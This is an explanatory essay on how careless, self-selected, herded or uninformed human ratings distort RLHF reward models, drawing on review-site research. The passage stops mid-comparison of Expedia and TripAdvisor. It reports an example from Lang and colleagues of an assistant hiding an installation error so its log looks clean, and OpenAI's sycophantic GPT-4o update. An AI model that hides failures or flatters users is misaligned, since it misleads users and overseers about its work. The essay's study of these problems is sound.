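# Feedback from people who never fully engaged with the output, and what it does to reward models

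## What a reward model learns from, and what it assumes about raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes an AI model using people's opinions of its outputs. A language model is first trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, which is a different skill from answering a question well. Developers therefore show people samples of the model's output, record which ones they like better, and adjust the model to produce more of the kind they like. These records are called preference data, and anyone whose judgments they include is a rater, whether a contractor paid by the hour or a ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down between other tasks.

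Raters differ widely in what they do before they judge an output. One might run the code or look up the citation, while another only glances at the layout. The standard method gives both judgments the same weight. How much harm this does depends on how the method uses judgments to shape the model's behavior.

### From ratings to behavior

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that most later systems adopted. The researchers built InstructGPT, a tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3, in three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the pairs within each ranking (a ranking of nine contains 36) to train a reward model, which is a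 language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, the predicted approval. Finally, the tuned GPT-3 wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

In that last stage, the reward model scores outputs that no person reads, so whatever it learned from the raters' choices affects far more than the pairs they judged. The effect can be large. Raters preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

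The step from choices to scores rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write r(A) for the score of output A and r(B) for the score of output B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training starts with the raters' choices and searches for the scores that make those choices most probable. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.

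Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that adding the same amount to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a reward of 1.5 has no meaning by itself. For the same reason, the winning output need not be good. Lambert's textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the chosen answer is often only the better of the answers shown, and that the model can still learn something from a pair of wrong answers.

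InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time. By that measure, a reward model predicts a rater's choices roughly as well as another rater does. Agreement is poor evidence that raters read carefully, though, because two people who both skim may well prefer the same output. A second group of contractors, hired without the screening test the first group had to pass, agreed with one another slightly more often, at 77.3%.

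### Where the ratings come from

Developers know more about paid annotators than about any other source of feedback. The employer can screen them, give them written instructions, time them and compare their answers. According to Lambert, professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular language models, and a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 over six weeks. Some employers supervise annotators closely. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) follows a laid-off content marketer who had to install monitoring software before she could start work for Mercor, a company that sells training data. One of her tasks was to grade chatbot conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practicing their English.

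The annotator in that task had not asked the questions and would never use the answers. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their contractors could only guess what a prompt's writer had wanted. The researchers also asked the contractors to flag potentially harmful outputs, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use them.

Raters may also have little time. A rater working on Google's Gemini told the Guardian that her limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words (reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025). Google responded that such ratings help measure its systems and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models" (quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*). Her account is therefore good evidence about working conditions but weak evidence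 about what trained Gemini. Some paid ratings may not be human at all. In *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, Schwartz (2026) cites a 404 Media report on the people who train OpenAI's models. According to the headline, they had cheated with AI. If they did so on rating tasks, some of the "human" preferences came from a machine.

Side-by-side choices come from users in the middle of their own work. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which one the user prefers, and Google does the same in AI Studio, its workbench for developers. These raters wrote the prompt, so they know what they wanted, but the company learns much less about them. It sees only a choice, which may be forced. *Stupid Feature*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, describes one pair of answers that differed only in a capital letter and other pairs in which both answers were wrong. Arena, a public site where people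 compare models, at least offers a "tie" button.

Thumbs data, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks under an answer, include the least information about the rater but may come with the fullest record of the conversation. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that a thumb allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that, for its business products, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, removes its link to the user's identity before use, and doesn't combine it with the user's other chats. This is sensible for privacy, but it also means that if someone gives a script a thumbs-up on Monday and opens a new chat on Tuesday to complain that it crashed, the complaint isn't linked to the thumbs-up.

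A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also rates only one output, whereas Bradley-Terry needs a comparison between two, so developers either use algorithms that accept single ratings or treat the clicks as a separate reward. OpenAI used them as a separate reward in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that turned out too flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, still calls the signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

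By 2026, developers don't rely on any one of these sources alone. Where a program can test an output, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct, they can reward the test result directly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also describes AI models that label the pairs in place of human raters. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the mix of human and AI preferences in the latest models. Developers still use human judgment where no test exists. 科技迷M gives financial analysis and advertising copy as examples, and reports that AI companies have paid billions of dollars to professionals who write detailed descriptions of good work in their field. Mercor alone reports about 30,000 of them at work each week. User ratings also help developers decide which version of a model to release. In all of this work, a careless rating is hard to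 catch because there is no test to check it against.

### How far the rater went

The effects of careless rating are easiest to see in code, because code can be tested. Suppose a shop owner asks for a script that merges two spreadsheets of orders. Answer A is long, tidy and full of comments, but it calls a function that does not exist and stops with an error. Answer B is short and plain, and it runs. What a rater can know about the two answers depends on engagement depth, meaning how far the rater went before judging: whether they saw, read, checked, used, or lived with the result.

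| Step | What the rater did | What the rater can now know | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw | Glanced at both answers | A is longer and better presented | Whether either one does the job |
| Read | Went through the text and the code | Both seem to follow the request | The missing function, unless the rater knows the library well |
| Checked | Ran both on sample files | A crashes, B produces a merged sheet | How B copes with messy real data |
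| Used | Ran B on the shop's own orders | B drops every order without a postcode | Slower damage |
| Lived with the result | Relied on the merged sheet for a month | The accounts are off, because B counted refunds as sales | Little, though by now other causes mix in |

A rater at the first step would reasonably choose A, which wins on length, polish and comments. These are surface cues, meaning features visible without checking. From the third step on, B wins. The two lowest rows show that B, though the better answer, has faults that running it on a sample would never reveal. A rater can also spend more time without reaching a deeper step. A programmer can run both scripts in a minute, while someone who cannot program may read for half an hour and stay at the second step.

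Annotators and users can engage with an output to different depths. An annotator can at most check an answer, if the time limit allows. A user can also put it to use, but the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons appear with the answer, so the user may click one before using the answer.

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, built a voting site that lets people check what programs do as well as read the code. Visitors ask for a program, two anonymous models write one each, and the site runs both and shows the results before the vote. In one example, two versions of a photo gallery page look equally reasonable as code, but only one displays a working gallery when run. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations in which code had run, then asked 15 AI models to predict them, first from the code alone and then with the output or screenshots added. Thirteen of the 15 improved.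 OpenAI's GPT-4o improved most, from 54.6% to 63.8%, while two models from one family got markedly worse, apparently because they handled the extra material poorly.

So, at least for those models, the results of running code carry information about people's preferences that is hard to get from the code alone. The experiment does not show how the same people would have voted without seeing those results. For that, Zhuo and colleagues rely on older studies in which people often misjudged whether code was correct when they had not run it.

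### What the label is supposed to mean

A reward model learns to predict a rater's label from the prompt and the complete output. This assumes that the label reflects the quality of the whole output. If a rater stops reading a ten-paragraph output after the second paragraph, the label reflects only those two paragraphs, but training treats it as a judgment of all ten.

A preference label doesn't record why the rater chose one response over another. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is wise to check a recent source. The rater preferred the second. The rater may have known the right name, thought the longer answer looked more thorough, or found the caveat responsible, and the label would be the same in each case.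 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, accordingly defines the learned score as representing whatever aspects of the response the rater was using.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze the same gap mathematically. Earlier theory assumed that raters see everything that happens and choose better outcomes more often, at the rates the formula gives. Under those assumptions, unlimited comparisons determine the true score up to a constant. The 2024 paper drops the first assumption. In its example, an AI assistant tries to install software, the installation fails, and the assistant sends the error message where the user will not see it. The user prefers the clean-looking log. Lang and colleagues prove that the reward model then learns how good the work looks to the rater. The proof covers a simplified setting, with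 one rater whose preferences are fixed, but raters commonly see only part of what happened. For example, ChatGPT users give a thumbs up or down to answers drawn from web pages that only the model has read.

### Random error and error that leans

Defenders of cheap ratings reasonably argue that errors cancel. If careless raters click more or less at random, enough comparisons will still put the better output ahead. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept this under three conditions: raters share an understanding of what they are judging, they hold stable views about it, and the rating task captures those views without distortion. Many simple comparisons of quality plausibly meet these conditions. *Position* argues that the case is different when ratings vary with features such as wording or the order of presentation.

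Suppose nine in ten of the raters who run the two scripts choose B, but 60% of raters never run anything. If those 60% choose at random, B still gets 66% of the votes. Its lead in score shrinks from about 2.2 to about 0.7, but it still ranks higher. If nine in ten of the 60% choose the tidier script instead, B gets only 42%, and the reward model learns to score the broken script higher. Collecting ten times as many votes from the same mix of raters would only make this result more certain. The bias toward tidiness is harmful only on pairs where the tidier output is less sound, and there may be many pairs where it is the sounder one.

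Liu and colleagues describe a standard statistical correction for unreliable raters, which multiplies the score gap in the formula by a reliability number that is high for careful raters and near zero for careless ones. A low number pulls the prediction toward 50%, which accounts for raters who choose at random. But as long as the number is positive, the formula still predicts that a rater will favor the better output, so it can't represent one who reliably prefers the worse script because it looks better.

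A developer also can't always work out afterwards which kind of rater cast the votes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between two outputs do not reveal the mix of rater types, no matter how the raters differ. Identifying the mix requires rankings of three or more outputs. If a developer knows only that B got 42% of the votes, the raters could be mostly skimmers with a few testers, or they could all have run both scripts and been nearly split. To distinguish these cases, the developer needs some record besides the vote, such as whether each rater ever pressed "run".

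## Who leaves a rating, and how earlier ratings sway later ones

A record of who pressed "run" would still cover only the people who left a rating. A user who reads an answer and closes the window leaves no rating, whether the answer was excellent or wrong in a way the user didn't notice. If the people who rate differ from those who don't, the ratings have selection bias.

Researchers who study consumer reviews have worked on this problem since the early 2000s. They have an advantage over AI developers because shops and travel sites have let them run experiments in which they reminded or paid customers who had not left a review to give one.

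### Fans buy first

Someone who expects to dislike a book rarely buys it, and so rarely reviews it. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, worked out what this does to an average rating. In their model each reader has two numbers. One is the appeal of whatever the reader can inspect before buying, such as the author's name. The other is how good the reader finds the book afterwards. If the two go together, the first buyers are also the people most likely to enjoy the book, and their average rating is too high by

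bias = ρ × σ × d

Here ρ is the correlation between appeal and later enjoyment, σ is the standard deviation of enjoyment across all readers, and d is how many standard deviations the early buyers' average appeal is above the average for all readers. Suppose appeal is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and only readers above 0.6 buy. Their average appeal is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for all readers, so d is about 1.04. If ρ is 0.5 and σ is 0.2 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, the first ratings are about 0.10 too high, even though every reviewer was honest. The bias disappears if everyone buys or if ρ is zero. It turns negative if the keenest buyers are the hardest to please, which Li and Hitt think may happen with some commercial software.

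An inflated average should fall as less devoted readers arrive. Li and Hitt followed the Amazon ratings of 2,203 hardback books and found a significant fall for 70.81% of them and a rise for 18.20%. The fitted curve starts about 0.4 stars above the long-run average and loses half of that excess in four to five weeks. Leaving out each book's first five reviews, which the author's friends might have written, made almost no difference. Of the 1,560 books whose ratings fell, 427 had ratings that dipped below their long-run average for some weeks. Li and Hitt attribute this dip to some readers who trusted the fans, bought the book and regretted it.

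Chatbot users presumably select themselves in a similar way. People who distrust AI on tax law ask an accountant instead, so the ratings of tax answers come mostly from people inclined to believe them. Arena removes part of this problem because the site, not the visitor, picks which two models answer.

Ratings may also fall because the same people become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of votes for Arena's "both are bad" option rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. Among 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month within the same identifier. The identifiers come from network addresses, so one may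 cover several people. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher on their first vote than newcomers in 2023. The most likely reason is that people had grown used to better models.

Li and Hitt's case for selection therefore rests less on the falling curve than on their finding that ratings were more likely to fall for authors with many earlier books, who have more fans to buy a new book first.

When Arena voters did pick a winner, the stronger model's share of those votes showed no trend in 2024. A thumbs-down is more like a "both are bad" vote, because the user compares the answer with a standard in their head. A developer who pools thumbs ratings from two years may therefore be mixing two standards, but side-by-side choices from those years should be easier to combine.

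### Strong views and short memories

Buyers also differ in how likely they are to write a review. Columbia Business School summarizes an analysis by Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl of more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms, including Amazon, Yelp and Expedia. Many of the reviews were extreme, and most of those were positive. People with favorable opinions were much more likely to write than people with moderate or negative ones. Reviewers who rated many products were less selective about which ones they rated, so their reviews gave a more representative picture.

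Many five-star reviews could also mean that most purchases go very well. To tell the difference, a researcher needs to know what customers who didn't post a review thought. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, had that information from a hotel group's guest survey, which showed each respondent's private rating whether or not they went on to post a public review. Guests with very good or very bad stays posted more often than guests with middling ones, and very unhappy guests posted most often. Across the 25 platforms, by contrast, pleased customers were the most likely to write. So a developer can't assume that people who leave no rating always hold the same kind of opinion.

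The hotel group also invited a random selection of survey takers to post reviews. Invitations increased posting among all guests, with the largest increase among those with middling stays, so the spread of solicited reviews was closer to that of private ratings. But solicited and unsolicited reviews overstated the private average equally, so the average score alone would not have shown the considerable change in who was posting. Even Karaman's baseline of private ratings leaves out guests who ignored the survey.

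Some silent customers may simply have forgotten. Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, model a traveler who has just come home. In each period the traveler posts a review with probability r. A traveler who doesn't post drops out for good with probability φ, perhaps because the trip has faded or other tasks have come up. The share who ever post is

r / (1 − (1 − φ)(1 − r))

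Suppose all travelers still in the pool are equally willing to post a rating, with a 5% chance each day. If those with memorable trips drop out at 5% a day, about 51% of them eventually post. If those with ordinary trips drop out at 30% a day, only 15% do.

Brandes and colleagues tested the idea at a European travel site that sent reminder emails one, two, five or nine days after a trip, with the day chosen at random. They compared travelers who had received a reminder with travelers who hadn't, the same number of days after their trips. The reminded group wrote 10% fewer extreme reviews. Under the model, reminders should have brought in a larger share of extreme reviews if people with extreme trips just enjoyed posting more.

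For thumbs data, this is a cheap idea to borrow. A later reminder might reach users with middling opinions who never thought of clicking.

### Paying for a review

*Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) analyzes an experiment that Airbnb ran from April 2014 to May 2016 on 654,868 listings that had no reviews yet. If a guest hadn't written a review about eight or nine days after leaving, Airbnb sent a reminder. For a random half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for a review.

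The coupon raised the review rate from 24.19% to 37.05% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 stars to 4.41. The drop looks small because the new average includes reviews that guests would have written anyway. If the coupon didn't change those reviews, the extra ones averaged about 4.28 stars, and roughly half of them gave five stars, compared with 63% of reviews in the control group. So guests who reviewed only because of the coupon were, on the whole, less pleased than those who would have reviewed without it. Even with the coupon, 63% of guests wrote nothing.

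On average, guests who wrote a review for the coupon had also had a worse stay than unpaid reviewers who gave the same number of stars. Reviewed trips in the coupon group were shorter and cheaper, which Fradkin and Holtz take as a sign that budget-conscious travelers responded most to the coupon.

The extra reviews didn't help later guests choose. Nights sold and complaint rates stayed about the same, and guests who booked those listings afterwards used Airbnb somewhat less. The reviews didn't help partly because Airbnb at the time showed an average rating only after three reviews and rounded it to the nearest half star, which hid most differences. The experiment is stronger evidence about who writes reviews for money than about how much ratings could help if they were displayed better.

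Glassdoor, where employees review their employers, requires visitors who have viewed three items, such as salaries or reviews, to contribute one before they can see more. Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, in *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, compared 188,623 reviews, some written under this rule and others voluntary. After adjusting for differences between the reviewers, they found that voluntary reviews were 1.4 percentage points more likely to give one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five. The averages differed by only 0.035 stars, but that was enough to change the order of some industries. Consulting ranked above advertising and marketing in the prompted reviews but below it in the voluntary ones.

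Glassdoor's visitors were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so other differences between them may explain part of this. Marinescu and colleagues therefore recruited 639 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and required some to review their main employer while letting others decline. Without an extra reward, two-thirds of those with a choice agreed to write, and their reviews tended to be more negative than the required ones. An extra 15 cents raised agreement to 83.9%, and this difference was no longer detectable. Each group had only about 50 people, and the difference in the spread of ratings without the extra reward falls short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.074).

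The researchers also found that, among people who had no choice about reviewing, those asked to think about how their review would help others gave lower ratings. This matters for anyone who writes instructions for annotators, because the request changed the ratings themselves, apart from any effect on who gave them.

### When the silent users don't know

In the hotel and Airbnb experiments, the customers who left no rating had stayed in the room, and on Mechanical Turk, the people who declined to rate an employer had worked for that employer. So a reminder or a coupon could elicit an opinion based on experience. Review sites also receive ratings from people who never bought the product, but these experiments mostly avoid that problem. AI feedback can't avoid it as easily, because a person can receive an answer without ever finding out whether it is right.

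In a hypothetical case, a confident but wrong answer reaches 1,000 users. Of these, 100 check it and find the mistake, and 20% of those 100 click thumbs-down. The other 900 like the answer and don't check it, and 5% of them click thumbs-up. The developer receives 45 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, so 69% of the ratings are positive.

The usual statistical correction for people who leave no rating weights each rating by one divided by the chance that such a person leaves one. A thumbs-down from someone who checked the output counts as 5 people, because one in five of those who checked left a rating, and a thumbs-up from someone who didn't check counts as 20, because only one in twenty of those people did.

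| Case | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clicks received | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| Reweighted for silence | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Everyone checks, then clicks | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |

The correction recovers what all 1,000 users would have said if each had clicked, provided that the silent users in each group agreed with those who clicked. But the developer wanted to know what they would have said after checking the answer. A pop-up that forced everyone to rate the answer on the spot would produce the same 90% without any weights.

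The uncorrected clicks were closer to the truth because users who had found the mistake were four times as likely to click. If a correct answer reaches the same 1,000 users, and satisfied users click thumbs-up 5% of the time whether or not they have checked it, it gets 50 thumbs-up and no thumbs-down. It then leads the answer with the mistake by 31 percentage points in the raw clicks, but by only 10 after reweighting.

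The result depends on which group clicks more readily. If 20% of the contented users clicked and only 5% of the checkers, the raw figure would be 97% positive, and reweighting to 90% would be a slight improvement. Neither case brings the figure close to zero. Getting more people to check has a larger effect. With the original click rates and 200 checkers instead of 100, the clicks would split evenly, 40 positive and 40 negative.

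Reweighting works better for qualities that users can judge without checking anything, such as whether an answer was curt. If users who found an answer curt seldom rate it, reweighting makes up for their missing ratings. For accuracy, a developer would first have to know which users checked the answer.

### One planted vote

All this assumes that raters judge independently. On most review sites they can see what others have said, and their ratings may shift toward the earlier ones, which is called herding.

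Early ratings matter much more when they sway later ones. Suppose everyone thinks a film deserves three stars, but someone plants a five-star rating at the start. If the next 99 people ignore it, the average after 100 ratings is 3.02. If each of them instead reports the midpoint between their own opinion and the displayed average, the final average is about 3.23, more than ten times as far from three.

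In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote to each of 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit over five months. The random assignment matters because a high rating might otherwise just reflect a good comment. One planted up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised final ratings by 25% on average. The 32% is a relative increase, so a 5% chance of an up-vote would become about 6.6%.

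Planted down-votes had no lasting effect. They attracted some further down-votes, but MIT News reports that even more users corrected them with up-votes. Duncan Watts of Microsoft Research, who was not involved in the study, wondered whether this asymmetry came from a generally positive mood on that site. Herding appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT or general news.

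A planted vote could raise a comment's rating through selection alone, by drawing in people who vote up everything, without changing anyone's mind. The researchers could follow the same users over time, and Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that they found little sign that planted votes drew in different kinds of people. However, the share of up-votes changed within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect came from changed opinions.

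A second experiment found much less lasting harm. *Culling the herd* (2016) describes a test with a telecommunications company that rented films on demand. The researchers moved films up or down in a list ranked by other customers' ratings. The false positions influenced what customers did, but later ratings brought the films back to their proper places fairly quickly. The researchers tentatively suggest that this happened because customers already knew a good deal about the films from elsewhere, whereas readers of a news site have no such knowledge of a stranger's comment. This explanation remains a plausible guess, because the two experiments also differ in other ways, including that the films cost money.

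If this is right, herding in AI feedback should depend on what the rater already knows about the subject. A nurse rating an answer about wound care can rely on her training, while someone who asked because they didn't know the subject has little to go on besides the answer and whatever hints surround it. Raters who never check the answer would then be the least informed and the easiest to sway.

Herding may distort rankings less than averages. Columbia Business School's *How Much Should We Trust Online Ratings?* (2013) summarizes a mathematical model by Omar Besbes and Marco Scarsini. In the model, a few early reviews can push a product's rating far up or down when later reviewers follow the crowd, but competing products usually keep their order. This is somewhat reassuring for reward models, which depend only on differences between scores, though early ratings that favor the worse of two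 closely matched outputs could still reverse their order.

Herding can sometimes make ratings more representative. In Karaman's hotel study, some guests saw the existing average while they wrote their reviews, and they shifted their public ratings toward it. Guests who post without an invitation tend to hold extreme views, so this shift partly offset that bias and made their reviews more representative. An AI developer who hides earlier ratings from self-selected raters should therefore expect more extreme ratings.

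### Where AI raters can influence one another

ChatGPT users don't see how other people rated a response, so the kind of herding that Muchnik and colleagues tested is unlikely in private chats. A well-known model name could have a similar effect. Arena publishes a leaderboard built from its votes, and visitors might favor an answer if they knew it came from the top model, so the site hides both names until they have voted. All the votes that Chen and colleagues analyzed were blind in this way, so we can't tell from them how much seeing the names would have changed people's choices.

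Airbnb introduced a similar rule for its reviews in 2014. Before then, whichever of the host and guest reviewed second could read the other's review first. Under the new rule, each review stayed hidden until both had written or 14 days had passed. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, tested the change in an experiment. Users retaliated less against bad reviews and reciprocated good ones less, and ratings fell. Chatbots don't publicly review their users, so the results on retaliation and reciprocity don't carry over to chatbot ratings.

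A visitor who has just seen a brilliant answer might also judge an ordinary pair more harshly in the next round. Chen and colleagues could test this because Arena chooses which models a visitor sees. They found that stronger models in the previous round did not make the next verdict harsher. The rise in standards they found built up over months.

Explanations written by AI change people's ratings. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate answers to everyday questions on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. Some raters saw an argument by GPT-4o that this answer was plausible, for instance because a bedroom is quiet. Others saw an argument against it, for instance that people in many households share bedrooms,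 and a third group saw both. The researchers compared the 3,000 ratings they collected with ratings from an earlier study in which raters saw no arguments.

| What the rater saw | Change for correct answers | Change for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Argument in favor | −0.26 and −0.44 | +0.47 and +0.45 |
| Argument against | −1.39 and −1.08 | −0.49 and −0.45 |
| Both arguments | −0.75 and −0.65 | +0.05 and −0.17 |

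The two figures in each cell come from two sets of questions, one about social situations and one about general common sense. An argument against a correct answer lowered its rating by more than a full point. With arguments on both sides, correct answers still lost about two-thirds of a point or more. Even an argument in favor lowered the ratings of correct answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that people who read a defense of something obvious may begin to question it.

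Outside knowledge may have protected the film customers, but it didn't protect these raters, even though any adult can answer the questions unaided. Both results can be true, because an argument gives people reasons that a bare rating doesn't. Palta's raters were also judging how plausible a single answer was, and the effect on choices between two long outputs could be larger or smaller.

An explanation can affect a dataset in the same way as an earlier rating. If every rater of an output reads the same explanation, they will tend to make errors in the same direction. By a standard formula, n ratings whose errors have correlation c carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With 100 ratings and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about nine independent ratings.

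Suggested labels can also sway ratings. Some annotation tools can fill in a proposed answer, from an AI model or an earlier rater, and ask the next person to confirm or change it. A rater who has barely looked at the output can accept the suggestion with one click, but correcting a bad one requires looking closely enough to recognize that it is bad. The suggestion then works much like the planted up-vote, though its effect is probably stronger because an annotator has to enter something, while users of the news site could skip a comment.

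Pay can have a similar effect even when raters can't see one another's work. Suppose an employer pays a bonus to raters who agree with the majority. In the earlier example of the shop owner's two scripts, a crowd made up mostly of skimmers gave only 42% of its votes to B, the script that runs. If the bonus depends on matching the majority of five other raters from that crowd, a careful rater earns it about 65% of the time by voting for A and about 35% of the time by voting for B. The rater is therefore more likely to earn the bonus by choosing the script that doesn't work. If other careful raters reason the same way, A's majority grows and the bonus for choosing it becomes more certain. The employer would see agreement rise and might mistake this for better work. It's unclear how many raters would do this, because they would need to guess how their colleagues vote, and annotators who work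 alone at home may have little idea.

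## Ratings from people who never bought, opened or used the thing

A shop can sometimes check whether a reviewer ever bought the product, but a customer who reviews a coat on one website may have bought it on another. Anderson and Simester (2014) avoided this problem in *Reviews Without a Purchase* by working with a large clothing company that was the only seller of its own brand.

### Loyal customers and unbought clothes

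Only registered users could review products on the company's website. The company's sales records linked purchases across all channels to individual customers, using credit card numbers and other identifying details, so the researchers could expect to find a sale if a reviewer had bought the item. They tried to match more than 300,000 reviews to these records and found no purchase for about 5%, according to Kellogg Insight's *Good Customers, Bad Reviews* (2013), an article from the business school where Anderson teaches.

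The researchers ruled out gifts and several other innocent explanations for the missing purchase records, and concluded that these customers had very likely never bought what they reviewed. The text of the reviews supports this. Reviews without a purchase record contained fewer remarks about fit or feel, which are hard to describe without having had the garment. They were also about 40% longer and often had several exclamation marks in a row. In an interview for On the Media's *Fake Online Reviews Real Fans*, Simester added that the reviewers used shorter words and digressed into stories about their families.

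Earlier research links long, elaborate accounts with deception. The missing remarks about fit are better evidence than length or exclamation marks, because a devoted customer might use both too when reviewing a coat she owns.

People without a recorded purchase were twice as likely as confirmed buyers to give the lowest rating. Simester estimated that their harsher reviews cut the reviewed items' revenue by 1 to 2%. Demand stayed lower for at least 12 months, according to Cision's *Deception in online reviews*, his summary for the general public.

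Rival companies are unlikely to have written these reviews. They came from more than 12,000 customers, who had each made, on average, over 150 purchases from the company they were criticizing. Simester first thought they were angry customers taking revenge for bad service, yet they kept buying after they posted the reviews. The researchers also considered whether people were posting often to raise their standing on the site. Kellogg Insight describes the evidence for this as poor, because these customers had bought many products they never reviewed, but Simester's own summary leaves the possibility open.

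Anderson and Simester prefer a different explanation, that these customers saw themselves as unofficial brand managers who liked the company, disapproved of something it had started to sell, and used the review form to say so. Their reviews often contained phrases such as "carry more" and "go back to", which make sense as requests to a shop but are little use to another shopper. The phrases are good evidence that the reviewers were addressing the company, but weaker evidence of their motive, because someone who wanted status could also write to the company.

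If the explanation is right, a one-star rating for a shirt might be a sincere and even well-informed opinion about the company's product range, but it would still be a poor measure of the shirt.

According to Simester, only about 15 in every 1,000 customers wrote reviews, and about one of those 15 reviewed something without having bought it. The researchers found the same pattern of lower ratings in Amazon book reviews, but that result is less certain because a reader can easily buy a book elsewhere or borrow it.

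### Votes on unopened posts

The effect of such ratings on an average depends on how common they are. Suppose a share u of all ratings comes from people with no experience of the product. Write N for their average rating and E for the average among people with experience. Then the overall average differs from E by

shift = u × (N − E)

If 5% of ratings come from people who never used the product, and their average differs from that of other raters by half a star, the overall average shifts by only 0.025 stars. If the share is 73%, the same gap shifts it by about 0.37 stars. Individual products with few reviews can move further. A shirt with four reviews averaging 4.5 stars drops to 3.8 when one more person gives it one star.

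Reddit users submit posts and links, and other users' votes determine which ones appear near the top. For *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) recorded everything that 309 users clicked, loaded or voted on within the site between August 2015 and July 2016. The participants voted on 41,540 posts. For 30,421 of them (73%), they had opened neither the content nor the comments before voting.

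Among participants who voted, 31% looked at a post's content or comments before fewer than a fifth of their votes, while about 17% did so before at least four-fifths. The researchers expected frequent voters to skip the content more often, since opening every post takes effort, but found no such relationship. A developer therefore couldn't identify careless voters by vote counts alone.

Glenski and colleagues recruited participants through posts on Reddit's topic pages. Volunteers needed an account at least a week old and had to install a browser extension and agree to the monitoring. Such volunteers may not vote like everyone else, and the researchers don't present them as typical of the public. The extension also missed private browsing windows and any activity while the user was signed out, so someone who had already read an article on a newspaper's website would appear to have voted without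 reading it. Some posts, such as one-line jokes, are only a title, so there is nothing more to open. The share of uninformed votes is therefore probably lower than 73%, although some people who did open an article will have closed it after a sentence.

*Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), a much larger study that didn't depend on volunteers, analyzes more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links, from 2017 to 2020. About 75% of the time, people shared links without clicking on them. NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* puts the total at around 80 billion shares in four years. The sample consisted of widely shared links, according to Penn State's account of the work, so the 75% figure may be different for obscure articles.

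Sharing differs from rating, since some people forward an article to make fun of it. But people more often shared links unread when the content was politically extreme or matched their own politics, and partisans did this more than politically neutral users. Much of the time, then, a share probably meant that the person agreed with the headline.

### Comparing a site that asks for proof with one that doesn't

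Some sites try to keep out uninformed ratings by requiring proof that a reviewer bought or used the thing reviewed. TripAdvisor and Expedia make a good comparison because they had different rules for reviewing the same hotels. Anyone could post a review on TripAdvisor, but Expedia customers could post only after booking at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months.

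For *Promotional Reviews* (2014), Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier collected the reviews of 2,931 hotels in medium-sized American cities. Each hotel had reviews on both sites in October 2011.

| Average across hotels | Expedia (booking required) | TripAdvisor (open to all) |
|---|---|---|
| Star rating | 3.95 | 3.52 |
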